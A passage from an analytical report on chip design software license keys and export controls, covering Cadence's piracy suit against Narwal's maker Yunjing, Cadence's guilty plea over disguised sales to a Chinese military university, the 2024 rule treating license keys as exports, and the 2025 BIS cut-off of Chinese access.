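The most far-reaching ruling came in Cadence's lawsuit against Yunjing Intelligent Innovation and four of its subsidiaries. Yunjing, based in Shenzhen, China, makes Narwal robot vacuum cleaners. In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described phone-home records of more than 200,000 unauthorized uses between January 2022 and July 2025. The records contained at least 80 user names linked to e-mail accounts at Narwal's domain.

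Cadence said it had been writing to ask the companies for an audit since at least 2024, and that they had not complied. If Cadence's records are right, the companies were still using its software after they asked the court in April 2025 to dismiss the lawsuit. The companies said their policies forbid unlicensed software and that they have no staff, equipment or operations in the United States. But when Cadence asked where any of its software on their computers had come from, they named a third-party website.

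On March 17, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge decides only whether the case can continue, not whether the plaintiff's allegations are true.

#### How a file in California brought in conduct in China

American courts presume that Congress's laws apply only within the United States. The judge accepted that section 1201 does not cover conduct entirely abroad. Unlike AzurEngine, Yunjing had no engineers in California, so the judge had to decide whether any of the alleged circumvention had happened in the United States.

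Both sides relied on an unpublished 2024 appeals decision, which said that what matters is "the location of the lock, not the location of the tool" that someone uses to break it. The companies argued that the lock was Cadence's license manager, which was on their own servers in China, while Cadence argued that it was the license file, which Cadence generates and maintains in San Jose. The judge decided that the two together formed the lock, because the statute says that an access control can be a "process" and a legitimate customer needs both to get into the software. Since part of this process takes place in California, she concluded that bypassing it counted as conduct in the United States.

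The companies pointed out that they had never been customers, so Cadence had never generated a file for them and their computers had never contacted an American server. The judge thought this view was too narrow. She reasoned that the license file system existed in California whether or not Cadence had made a file for a particular user, and that the companies had allegedly used counterfeit files to avoid it.

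One could argue against this reasoning that Cadence generates the keys in California, but the access control operates in China because the license check runs on the customer's own network. *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, considers the result correct but its implications "sweeping". Under the ruling, American copyright owners could claim the law's protection almost anywhere in the world if they keep part of their access control in the United States. Other judges do not have to follow the decision, and an appeals court could still reject it.

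#### How pirated software produced a contract

The court also needed authority over companies with no operations in California. The judge found that the harm to Cadence there was one basis for it, because the companies knew whose software they were using and that its owner was in the United States. Contracts to advertise Narwal products to Americans strengthened this argument, though she did not consider them necessary.

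Another basis was Cadence's license agreement, which requires users to accept the jurisdiction of California courts. Users normally have to click to accept these terms before they can install the software. The pirated version's installer clicked automatically, so the companies said they had never agreed to them. The judge disagreed, because under California law agreement depends on outward conduct rather than private intentions, and the companies had chosen to use an installer that accepted the terms for them.

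The companies also argued that their employees had no authority to sign contracts. But the judge provisionally found that Narwal had approved its employees' conduct. She relied on the activity under 80 user names and on Narwal's advertisements for engineers skilled in Cadence's software, which suggested to her that the company knew its staff were using it. She considered it irrelevant that the terms had arrived through a piracy website, since a postal worker who delivers a contract does not become a party to it.

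In 2021, a federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite conclusion about pirated Ansys software, holding that no contract existed because the user had not paid for a license. Martínez-Olguín replied that a contract can rest on an exchange of rights or promises without payment. Vendors therefore cannot count on every court to find that a pirate has accepted their terms.

#### What remains undecided

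Cadence still has to prove that the companies used its software as alleged. The companies may argue that the agreement is invalid because it sets no price, or that it is unfair because it disadvantages people who do not read English and commits only the user to California's courts. Neither side has fully argued whether Chinese law should decide if a contract exists. The judge has not considered damages, and a judgment might be hard to enforce against assets in China.

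One of the defendants has filed two antitrust lawsuits in China against Cadence's subsidiaries there. Cadence told the California court that it learned of the lawsuits only on November 24, 2025, and asked to add documents from them to the record. The judge refused because she did not need the documents and they contained unproven allegations. Her order does not describe the antitrust claims in detail, but the lawsuits show that a vendor with a business in China can also be sued there.

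### What the lawsuits achieved

The table shows the possible statutory damages in the four cases where the number of alleged uses is public, assuming a court treats each alleged use as a separate act.

| Defendant | Alleged uses | Range at $200 to $2,500 each | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti | 39,000 | $7.8 million to $97.5 million | $18 million settlement and permanent injunction |
| AzurEngine | 15,000 | $3 million to $37.5 million | Preliminary injunction |
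| Sunlune | 11,000 | $2.2 million to $27.5 million | $27.5 million default judgment and permanent injunction |
| Yunjing | 200,000 | $40 million to $500 million | Case allowed to proceed in March 2026 |

Of the four, only Ubiquiti is known to have paid. Its settlement shows how the threat of statutory damages can produce money without a trial, since even the minimum for 39,000 uses would have been a substantial sum. Vendors have also obtained injunctions within weeks of filing suit. These orders are most useful against a company that wants to stay in business in the United States. Ubiquiti was based in San Jose and made tens of millions of dollars in profit each quarter, so it had good reason to settle and obey. Sunlune was also in Silicon Valley but kept using the software for weeks after agreeing to an injunction.

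A defendant's location alone therefore does not determine whether it will comply. The website in Vietnam went offline even though its alleged operator never came to court. But a vendor that wants payment needs a defendant with money, preferably with assets or sales that an American court can reach. Yunjing has no operations in the United States, but its advertising there suggests that it has a market to protect. A Chinese company that sells only at home would have much less to lose by ignoring an American court.

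The courts also act only after someone has used the software. In the Ubiquiti case, the alleged misuse ran for about two years before Synopsys noticed it. In the Yunjing case, Cadence's records begin in 2022, but the earliest letters it mentions are from 2024. Engineers can design a chip in that time, and none of these rulings took a finished design away from the company that made it. Litigation therefore has the same weakness for a government as phone-home detection.

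Filed cases are also a biased sample of misuse. A vendor can sue only over misuse that it has detected and traced to someone, and it has little reason to sue a user who cannot pay. The cases therefore leave out companies whose design computers never connect to the internet, as well as many small or distant users. They also leave out companies that bought a license after the vendor's first letter, so the court record may understate how well pressure outside court works. Piracy suits also do not cover sales that a vendor made despite a government ban, as in the criminal case that the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) brought over Cadence's dealings with a Chinese military university. The lawsuits show that vendors can catch some users of counterfeit keys and make some of them stop or pay, but not what share of these users are caught.

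## Sanctioned customers and the sellers' incentives, 2015 to 2023

Export controls require vendors to withhold license keys from some customers who are willing to pay. Vendors protect their revenue when they pursue pirates, but they lose revenue, possibly to a competitor, when they turn away sanctioned customers. Phone-home reporting doesn't help much with enforcing these controls, because a sanctioned customer with a genuine key looks like any other customer.

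The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. Its Entity List names organizations that may not receive products covered by the export rules unless the seller gets a government license, which is a permit unrelated to license keys. BIS publishes the names but relies on sellers to recognize the organizations behind them. Cadence kept supplying a Chinese military university for about five years after BIS listed it.

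### A customer with two names

The National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put it on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, because it had used American components to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. That same day, Cadence's export control officer e-mailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need a government license.

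Cadence's Chinese subsidiary already had the university as a customer under another name. Since at least 2002 it had sold to an account called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), listed in its database at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. That address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), whose facts Cadence admitted, the subsidiary knew that CSCC was the university and kept selling to it until September 2020.

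In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, the sales executive responsible for the account wrote to a professor at the university that future projects could go ahead under CSCC's name or any other. The professor chose CSCC. Cadence employees installed equipment on the campus, at addresses other than those on CSCC's purchase orders. They also e-mailed license keys to university addresses, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals.

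Some of the employees hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff. In October 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly e-mail about Chinese customers and resend it without the reference to the People's Liberation Army. Until 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer. That officer had trained several of the salespeople involved, and employees in at least one session were told to report customers with military ties or addresses at prohibited destinations.

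Software made up only a small part of what the university received. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* values the 56 exports to CSCC at $45.3 million:

| Type of export | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware sales | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware loans | 22 | $9.9 million |
| Reusable circuit designs and related technology | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software sales | 17 | $2.6 million |

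Somebody had to deliver the hardware and technicians had to visit it, so more Cadence employees saw where it went than if the company had sold only programs and keys. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another said it had no e-mail or internet access.

### Who had a reason to stop the sales

Cadence held back shipments to CSCC in 2016, but only because CSCC was late with a payment, not because of export controls. That August, Cadence's vice president for Asia Pacific complained that the company was losing business to competitors as a result. He mentioned in the same exchange that CSCC was behind the TianHe supercomputer. Sales continued, totaling more than $43 million over the following years.

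Credit checks also produced one of the clearest warnings. In April 2020, a credit manager reported that Cadence had been reviewing CSCC since 2011 without ever seeing its finances, and that there was "literally nothing about them in English". A colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A vice president in finance suggested relying instead on CSCC's payment history, which could make up for missing accounts in a credit decision but could not establish who the customer was. Cadence went on to export another $15.6 million to CSCC.

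Commissions gave some employees a personal reason to continue. In 2020, commissions that may have come from sales to CSCC made up almost half the total pay of the sales executive on the account. For three higher-ranking sales employees, the share was between 0.47 and 1.44 percent. Commissions may therefore explain the sales executive's conduct, but they hardly explain why the managers continued. The managers seem to have worried more about competitors and keeping an important customer. In 2018, the regional vice president, a "good friend" of CSCC's chief executive, wrote that he was tired of the chief executive's complaints.

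The university's account was small for Cadence, with goods and loans worth about $9 million a year. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (Kleinhans, 2022) puts Cadence's 2021 sales in China at $378 million. The company had little to gain from the account compared with the risk, but the people who handled it had more to gain and could leave most of the risk to the company.

### From CSCC to Phytium

Cadence's compliance staff discovered CSCC's connection to the university in mid-2020, when a change in the rules on military customers prompted them to review the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained the university e-mail addresses and records of the campus installations. Cadence ended the relationship on September 10.

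In early October, the head of CSCC sent a complaint that reached several senior executives. He listed other American companies that he said were still supplying CSCC. He also said that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, a chip design company that supplied processors for the TianHe computers. One executive pointed out to the others that Cadence's competitors had not stopped. If only one vendor obeys the rules, it may lose the customer to competitors that still supply the tools.

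Phytium was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was legally separate from the university, checked its addresses and obtained a signed assurance that no listed organization would use the products. Cadence then let Phytium take over CSCC's contracts without paying for them. But during Cadence's routine inventory audit that winter, the sales executive gave the same university professor as the contact for both companies, and a colleague called them "the same customer".

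The loaned machines were harder to deal with. In November, a sales director warned that the customer was using all of them, could not delay its projects, and had ordered almost $20 million of products that year. A vice president replied that "our first priority is to keep them happy". Cadence transferred software and circuit designs to Phytium until February 2021, which broke a rule against dealing in items that someone has already exported illegally. It stopped on March 31 after an internal review, before moving any hardware, and BIS listed Phytium eight days later.

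BIS was also slow to act against CSCC. It subpoenaed Cadence's records in February 2021 but waited until November to send Cadence an is-informed letter, which tells a particular company that specified exports now need a government license. It added CSCC to the Entity List in June 2022, more than seven years after it added the university. Until then, a vendor that only checked customers' names against the list would have found no match for CSCC.

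### What Cadence paid

On July 28, 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and settled a parallel civil case with BIS. Cadence admitted willful violations in the criminal case, while BIS alleged in its civil charges over the sales that the company had "reason to know" who the customer was.

The agencies also published different counts. The plea agreement and the formal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, both give at least 56 illegal exports through September 2020. A press release from the same day, the department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives at least 59, as does its case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). BIS counted 61 violations: the 56 exports, two charges over Phytium and three over downloads by other listed companies. The three download charges would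 account for the difference between 56 and 59, but those downloads continued until December 2021 and did not go to the university. The department has not explained its figure, whereas Cadence admitted the 56 exports and BIS itemized them, so 56 is the safer count.

The penalties overlap because each agency gave Cadence credit for part of what it paid the other:

| | Justice Department | BIS |
|---|---|---|
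| Fine or civil penalty | $72.5 million | $95.3 million |
| Forfeiture | $45.3 million | None |
| Credit for payment to the other agency | −$24.8 million | −$47.7 million |
| Net amount | $93.0 million | $47.7 million |

The net amounts add up to $140.6 million before rounding, which Cadence paid during its 2025 fiscal year, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's accounts. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss describes the $24.8 million as a credit for cooperation, but the plea agreement ties it to the BIS payment. Cadence had separately received a 20 percent discount on the maximum fine for cooperating and improving its compliance. It did not get full credit for cooperation, partly because it had not taken the initiative in arranging interviews with some employees in China. It also accepted three years' probation and must give BIS two audits of its export compliance.

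Cadence paid about three times the value of the exports. If a seller kept the full value of such sales whenever it escaped detection, it would gain on average if its chance of being caught were below about one in three. This ignores the cost of supplying the products, legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, which make such sales less attractive. But the penalty came a decade after BIS listed the university, and the sales executive kept the job until September 2024, more than three years after the subpoena. The plea agreement leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals.

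### Downloads without keys

The three remaining BIS charges show how license keys can enforce sanctions. Between 2016 and 2021, Huawei, the Chinese chip factory SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron downloaded Cadence software after BIS had listed them. Cadence had procedures for ending business with listed customers, but gaps in its systems allowed the downloads. Most of the downloaded software was unusable because Cadence had not issued the keys for it.

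When Cadence intended to refuse a customer, withholding keys limited the damage from other mistakes. The keys offered no protection in CSCC's case because Cadence employees sent them to the university.

### Cutting off ZTE and Huawei

The US government had meanwhile cut off two much larger customers. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, lost its American suppliers for about three months in 2018. In May 2019 the government added Huawei, ZTE's bigger rival, to the Entity List. Both bans covered chip design software along with many other products. According to Richardson and Aarne, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thought the software restrictions were so successful that they inspired new ones in 2022.

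The loss of American components is a likelier cause of ZTE's troubles than the loss of design software. Most of its existing license keys would probably have outlasted the three-month ban, which could have cut it off from updates and support but not from the tools those keys unlocked.

### The August 2022 control

In August 2022, BIS restricted a type of software instead of a particular customer. The rule covers tools for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a tiny switch whose gate turns the current on and off. In this design, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, so it can control the current better as the transistor shrinks. Kleinhans, who works on technology and geopolitics at a German think tank, describes the design as necessary for features smaller than 3 nm. The several dozen countries that coordinate export controls under the Wassenaar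 Arrangement had agreed on the restriction in December 2021.

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens publicly complained that the rule was unclear. They did not know, for example, whether it covered a program that also designs chips with older transistors. Richardson and Aarne argue that this ambiguity let the vendors adapt their tools and keep selling similar ones in China without the gate-all-around functions. License keys suit this approach because they already let vendors sell a program feature by feature. But the tools still on sale are advanced, and engineers can improve a chip without making its transistors smaller.

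### Whether design software is a chokepoint

Kleinhans describes a chokepoint as an indispensable product that very few companies control and that newcomers would struggle to make. Chip design software fits this description well. The three big vendors take more than 75 percent of global revenue and, according to earlier analyses, held about 90 percent of the Chinese market. No other company covers the whole design process, which has more than 40 steps. Vendors typically spend over 35 percent of their revenue on research, and engineers dislike learning new tools. Chip factories also have reason to prefer a few suppliers, because they have to work closely with each one to represent a new manufacturing process correctly in its software.

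The vendors could also survive losing their Chinese sales. China provided only about 15 or 16 percent of Cadence's and Synopsys's revenue, compared with more than 30 percent for some American makers of chip manufacturing equipment. Kleinhans concludes that the software can be a chokepoint in the medium term, and that the gate-all-around control alone would probably be enough to hold back Chinese chip design.

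He also describes how restrictions encourage Chinese competitors. By 2022 there were an estimated 30 to 50 of them, many founded after 2018, when the rivalry between the two countries intensified. Former executives of Synopsys and Cadence had started several. Empyrean, the largest, had a market value of $8.4 billion in August 2022, about 100 times its revenue for the previous year. Yet it offered a complete set of tools only for analog chips and hoped to have one for the most advanced processors by 2030. Richardson and Aarne, writing later, say it has a complete set for 28 nm chips. Kleinhans expects Chinese vendors to compete in particular steps of the process, but thinks it highly unlikely that any will match the American companies at the cutting edge this decade.

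Richardson and Aarne mostly accept that the American tools are hard to replace, but they object that Chinese companies can still get hold of them. A chokepoint fails if customers find a substitute or can still get the original product, and Kleinhans's paper is mainly about substitutes. The CSCC sales support Richardson and Aarne's argument, at least for the years before 2020.

### How Huawei might have designed its 7 nm chip

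In 2023, four years after the ban, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Richardson and Aarne assume that Huawei used restricted American software, and they consider piracy, existing licenses and shell companies as possible explanations.

They think piracy is the least likely possibility, mainly because of the risk of lawsuits abroad. The factory's license check is a weaker safeguard in this case because SMIC was also under American sanctions. The BIS order also shows that Huawei was still downloading Cadence software after its listing, but not that it obtained counterfeit keys or used the downloads for this chip. Piracy therefore remains possible but unproven.

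Huawei could also have used software that it had bought legally. Richardson and Aarne cite different sources that put the usual length of its contracts at one year and at three. They also report a rumor that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the 2022 controls, but this is hard to reconcile with the Entity List, since an American vendor would have needed government permission for such a deal at any time after May 2019. A three-year license signed just before the 2019 ban is more plausible. It would have run until spring 2022, when much of the design work for a 2023 phone could have been finished, and a perpetual license would not have expired at all. Huawei had already designed 7 nm chips for TSMC to manufacture, so its older tools were advanced enough, although it would have had to adapt to SMIC's process without the vendors' help.

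Richardson and Aarne consider shell companies and other intermediaries the most likely route. They argue that a buyer can set up a company in days, while the authorities may take years to shut it down. BIS also has a small budget and databases that regularly crash. Their evidence about Huawei itself is thin. They mention a failed attempt to share software licenses through a joint project with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, and speculation about Amedac, a Chinese joint venture in which Synopsys has a 20 percent stake. Neither shows that Huawei got software this way.

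The Cadence case, which became public later, makes this explanation more credible. In 2019, the subsidiary's plans for CSCC included strong support for a "7nm project", so a sanctioned customer was getting help with chips of this class under another name. But the CSCC account was already 13 years old when BIS listed the university, and it survived because Cadence employees knew about the connection and protected it. Huawei would have needed either similarly cooperative sellers or a much better way to hide its identity.

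On the public evidence, existing licenses seem at least as plausible a source of Huawei's design software as shell companies. Huawei may also have combined several sources, since chip designers commonly mix tools from different vendors and Chinese companies already had products for some design steps.

### Software controls that came with hardware controls

Neither Huawei's earlier difficulties nor the chip's existence proves whether the software ban worked. Richardson and Aarne observe that every restriction on design software had come with restrictions on hardware. The ban on Huawei also cut it off from American processors and TSMC's manufacturing services. A company that cannot get its chips made will suffer whether or not its design software still runs, so analysts who credited the software controls may have been seeing the effects of the hardware controls.

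However, the same problem undermines Richardson and Aarne's own conclusion that the hardware controls had a tangible effect and the software controls did not. If the two are always imposed together, the overall result cannot show how much each contributed. Their example of a hardware control that worked is also doubtful. They write that SMIC stopped its 14 nm production within a year of the broad October 2022 controls because it lacked American equipment, but during that year SMIC was making Huawei's more advanced 7 nm chip.

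The August 2022 rule was no better as a test. The broader October controls, which covered AI chips and manufacturing equipment, followed within two months. At the time, Samsung was the only company manufacturing with gate-all-around transistors, and it had few customers for them, so hardly any Chinese chip could have failed that early for lack of this software.

### Moving the software to the cloud

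Vendors could close the leaks by no longer giving customers copies of the software. Richardson and Aarne discuss a proposal to offer it only through the cloud, with stricter checks on who the customers are. The vendor or cloud provider could then notice when customers share licenses or when a supposedly European customer is most active in China. All three big vendors already offered cloud versions, but they also sold software for customers to install themselves.

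Cloud-only software would deal well with leftover licenses. A vendor could cut off a newly sanctioned customer the same day, and pirates would have no installed program to copy. But it would be a problem for legitimate customers with isolated design networks, and many would probably resist.

Intermediaries would remain a problem. An industry expert told Richardson and Aarne that unless vendors also inspected customers' premises, determined customers could use false identity documents, conceal their location and keep buying through other companies. The Cadence case supports this warning about paperwork. Cadence asked CSCC for a written assurance about its end users in January 2019, then kept selling to it for more than a year and a half. Phytium passed a check of its corporate status and addresses and signed the documents Cadence requested.

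Years before anyone acted, Cadence had enough information to identify the university. Better usage data would have helped only if it had reached somebody with the authority to refuse the sale and no stake in making it. Richardson and Aarne recognize that vendors may have a financial reason to ignore warning signs, and say that any system of customer checks must give vendors a reason to look for them. Cloud records could at least make it easier for a government to discover later what a vendor had ignored.

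They think the case for a cloud requirement is strongest if it covers only software for designing gate-all-around chips, because few companies were designing them and the burden would be small. That advantage has shrunk since TSMC adopted gate-all-around transistors for its 2 nm process, which means there are many more customers to check.

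## License keys treated as exports, and the China cut-off of 2025

Before December 2024, US export regulations had no rule specifically about license keys. They covered software and "access information", which lets someone open encrypted software or technology, but BIS did not count an ordinary license key as access information. A vendor could therefore argue that it exported nothing new when it sent a renewal key to a sanctioned customer, because the customer already had the program. BIS ruled out that argument on December 2, 2024.

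### What section 734.19 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a paragraph on license keys to section 734.19 of the export regulations in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule that deals mostly with chip manufacturing equipment and memory chips. Vendors had to comply with the part on keys immediately, but had until December 31 to comply with most of the other changes.

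Under the new paragraph, a license key has the same export classification as the software it unlocks, and so does a key that renews an existing license. If a vendor needs a government license to send a customer a program, it also needs one to send the key, even if the customer already had access to the program and only wants to keep using it. A government license for the software normally covers its keys until the government license expires, but it does not cover upgrades.

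BIS made an exception for keys that switch on dormant functions in a product the customer can already use, and has separate policies for them that vary by type of product. It may be hard to tell which keys for chip design software qualify, because vendors sell the software feature by feature. BIS invited comments on this question and on whether to also regulate other kinds of keys and access controls.

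BIS described the paragraph as a clarification, but the law firm WilmerHale saw it as an expansion. The firm told clients in *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* that a vendor now exports its software again each time it supplies a key. If BIS only clarified an existing rule, some of the keys that vendors sent to sanctioned customers before December 2024 may already have been illegal.

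WilmerHale also warned that vendors might have to deactivate a customer's access if the controls changed after the original export. The rule supports this less clearly, since it applies a new license requirement to "subsequent exports" of the software and the key. The big vendors have not published any way to switch off a working key on a customer's own server.

BIS named chip design tools as one reason for the change, but the paragraph applies to any controlled software or hardware that needs a license key. *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, highlights Russia and Belarus, where American companies need government licenses to supply many ordinary kinds of software. The December 2024 rule also requires a vendor to get a government license for chip design software if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer in China or another country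 under a US arms embargo will use the software to design advanced chips.

### A key that expires after the rules change

Suppose the small design firm, with four seats for a timing tool and a key that expires on December 31, 2027, is in China. The vendor needed no government license when it sold the tool, but in July 2027 BIS begins to require one. Nothing changes on the firm's server, so its engineers can keep using the tool until the key expires more than five months later.

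The vendor, however, can no longer send the firm an update without permission. If the license server breaks down, the vendor presumably also needs permission to issue a key for the replacement machine, since that is a new key for controlled software. On January 1, 2028, the server rejects every request. The firm already has a legal copy of the program, but the renewal key is now a controlled export. If BIS refuses permission, the firm has a complete installation that it cannot run. The result would be the same if BIS had put the firm on the Entity List instead of controlling the tool.

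A customer whose key has no expiration date avoids the last step, but a perpetual license does not always come with a perpetual key. Aldec, a smaller chip design software vendor, explains in *Why Does My License Expire?* that it renews the keys for its perpetual licenses every year. Customers who give up maintenance can ask for a renewable archived license that lasts five years. If one of these customers came under sanctions, it could eventually lose the use of software it had bought outright.

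Each renewal also gives the vendor another chance to check who the customer is. The December 2024 rule added eight warning signs for exporters, including a customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Cadence's records contained a similar clue, since they listed the same professor as the contact for both CSCC and Phytium.

### The letters of May 2025

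Less than six months after the rule on keys, BIS restricted chip design software for all of China by sending "is informed" letters to the three big vendors, without publishing a new regulation.

Cadence received its letter on May 23, 2025. According to the company's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, Cadence needed a government license to supply EDA software and technology classified as 3D991 or 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China. The requirement also covered Chinese "military end users" anywhere in the world. BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the products would go to a military use or user.

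These two classifications cover everyday products. In the case over Cadence's sales to the Chinese military university, Bureau of Industry and Security lawyers had applied them to design software and reusable circuit designs. The lawyers had put some of Cadence's hardware in a third class, 3B991, which Cadence did not mention when it described the May letter.

BIS notified Siemens on the same day, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025). Hemmelgarn, the head of Siemens' industrial software business, wrote on June 4 that Siemens had restricted access to everything in the two classes. Synopsys received its letter on May 29, six days after the others, and warned investors that day that its assessment of the impact could change (Synopsys, 2025).

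The letters were unusually broad. The one BIS sent Cadence in November 2021 had named a single customer, CSCC, as a likely front for the military university, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Another law firm, Kirkland, in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, called the broader approach a novel use of such letters to treat China itself as the risk. BIS had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip for China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and in June 2026 the government sent a letter to the AI developer Anthropic about two of its models.

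A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS can act quickly without drafting a rule for a whole industry. However, vendors that receive no letter can keep selling. This weakness was minor in chip design software because three companies supplied most of the Chinese market.

### What stopped and what kept running

Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) cites a source at a Chinese chip design company who said that by May 29, customers in mainland China could not download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre, a program that checks finished layouts. Synopsys's software was still available, but its letter had arrived only that day. Synopsys must have restricted some products later, because it restored access to them in July.

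Software already installed on customers' servers kept working. Kirkland wrote that the letters did not affect copies installed in China before the letters took effect, although vendors could not supply updates, patches or other services for those copies. Caixin also reported that existing licenses remained usable, but that detail comes from an AI-generated digest of its article. Kirkland's account is stronger evidence, and it fits the way license keys work. None of the vendors announced that it had disabled an installed program.

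BIS withdrew the requirements on July 2, effective immediately. Cadence was "in the process of restoring access" for affected customers, according to the filing quoted by TipRanks (*Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*). A Siemens spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily that the company had restored full access and resumed sales and support (*BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025).

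| Product or service | Status during the cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New sales | Stopped at Siemens | Siemens said in July that it had resumed them |
| Downloads | Blocked for Cadence's software and Siemens' Calibre by May 29 | Chinese customer quoted by Caixin |
| Updates and patches | Prohibited without a government license | Kirkland |
| Technical support | Stopped at Siemens | Siemens said in July that it had resumed it |
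| New and renewal keys | Needed a government license | Section 734.19 combined with the letters |
| Installed software with a valid key | Kept running | Kirkland and Caixin |

The entry for keys is inferred from the rules. The letters covered software in class 3D991, and section 734.19 puts a key in the same class as the software it unlocks, so a vendor could not lawfully renew a Chinese customer's key without permission. In their public statements, the vendors did not say how many keys they withheld or whether BIS granted any government licenses before it withdrew the letters.

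### How many licenses would have expired

The restrictions lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys. A simple calculation gives an idea of how many customers could have lost their tools in that time:

share of licenses that expire = length of the cut-off ÷ length of each license

Forty days is about 11 percent of a one-year license and just under 4 percent of a three-year license, the two contract lengths that Richardson and Aarne found reported for Huawei.

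| License length | 34-day cut-off | 40-day cut-off | One-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9.3% | 11.0% | 100% |
| Three years | 3.1% | 3.7% | 33.3% |

This is an illustration, since the vendors do not publish their renewal dates. It assumes that:

- renewals are spread evenly over the year
- each license has one key that lasts for its full term
- no customer renews early
- the vendor refuses every renewal, and BIS grants no exceptions

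The actual share could be higher or lower. If many Chinese contracts ended on June 30, the cut-off would have affected all of them, but not a customer that had renewed in April. It would also affect more active licenses than the contract length suggests if the vendor requires a new key during a multi-year subscription.

The figures are also higher than the share of working time lost, because the licenses expire gradually. Almost no one-year licenses have lapsed on the first day, and 11 percent have lapsed by the last. Over the 40 days, holders of one-year licenses would lose about 5.5 percent of their access on average, and holders of three-year licenses about 1.8 percent.

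An individual company's risk may be greater than 11 percent, however, because designing a chip requires many tools. If a company has ten one-year licenses with unrelated expiration dates, the chance that at least one lapses within 40 days is about 69 percent. For ten three-year licenses, it is about 31 percent. A company that renews all its licenses on the same date would be less likely to have a license lapse in that period, but could lose all its tools at once.

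The loss of updates and support could do damage sooner, because it affected every customer from the first day. A design team that finds a fault in its layout tool shortly before sending a chip to the factory may need a patch that week. A team may also need new software to work with a factory's latest PDK. Richardson and Aarne estimated that PDKs are updated roughly monthly, so many factories would have issued at least one update during the cut-off. Whether a team could have managed with its old version would depend on the factory and the changes.

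### The effects on vendors and customers

Synopsys earned nearly $1 billion in China in its 2024 fiscal year, about 16 percent of its total sales, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump*. If that revenue had arrived evenly, the 34-day cut-off would have put roughly $90 million in sales at risk. The permanent loss was probably smaller, because customers could still use their existing licenses and place delayed orders in July.

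Synopsys did not give its own figure when the restrictions ended, saying on July 2 only that it was still assessing their effect on its business and finances. Siemens said it appreciated its customers' patience and understood the inconvenience.

By late 2026, Cadence had raised its revenue forecast for the year three times, to growth of about 21 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cadence Design Systems beats Q3 2026 estimates and raises its full-year outlook* (2026). Its management attributed the growth to demand for AI chips. These worldwide results could hide a loss of Chinese business, but the 40-day interruption evidently did the company no lasting harm large enough for investors to notice.

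The effects on Chinese chip designers are harder to establish, because there seem to be no public figures for how many chips the cut-off delayed or how many licenses expired during it. Customers may have lost little, since most of their keys should have stayed valid. They may also have preferred not to disclose their difficulties. Investors expected Chinese vendors to benefit, and the vendors' shares jumped when the news came out.

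### How trade talks ended the cut-off

The letters came during a dispute over rare earth minerals, for which American manufacturers depended on China. Kirkland linked them to the US government's attempts to gain leverage in negotiations over the minerals and predicted that BIS might withdraw them if relations improved. In June, the two governments agreed that China would ease its restrictions on critical minerals and that the United States would remove some of its export controls. BIS withdrew the letters less than a month later.

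Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS lifted similar restrictions on Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company that exports oil and gas products, on the same day it lifted those on chip design software. This is another sign that the software restrictions were part of a wider bargain, since the two kinds of products have little in common as military risks but both were useful in the talks.

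The official reason for the letters was the danger of military use. In describing the withdrawal, the vendors did not mention any new evidence that this danger had fallen. Officials may have believed in the risk and still decided that access to minerals mattered more. But license keys deny access only as they expire, so they work poorly for a control that the government may give up in negotiations within weeks. The control would have to last at least a year to stop every one-year license and three years to stop every three-year license. The immediate loss of support and the threat of later expirations may have been enough for bargaining.

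Some sales remained restricted after the withdrawal. The letter to Enterprise Products stated that other controls still applied, including those based on a product's intended use or user. Siemens restored access subject to the remaining export laws. A vendor still needed a government license to renew the key of a Chinese company on the Entity List.

### Whether the cut-off helped Chinese competitors

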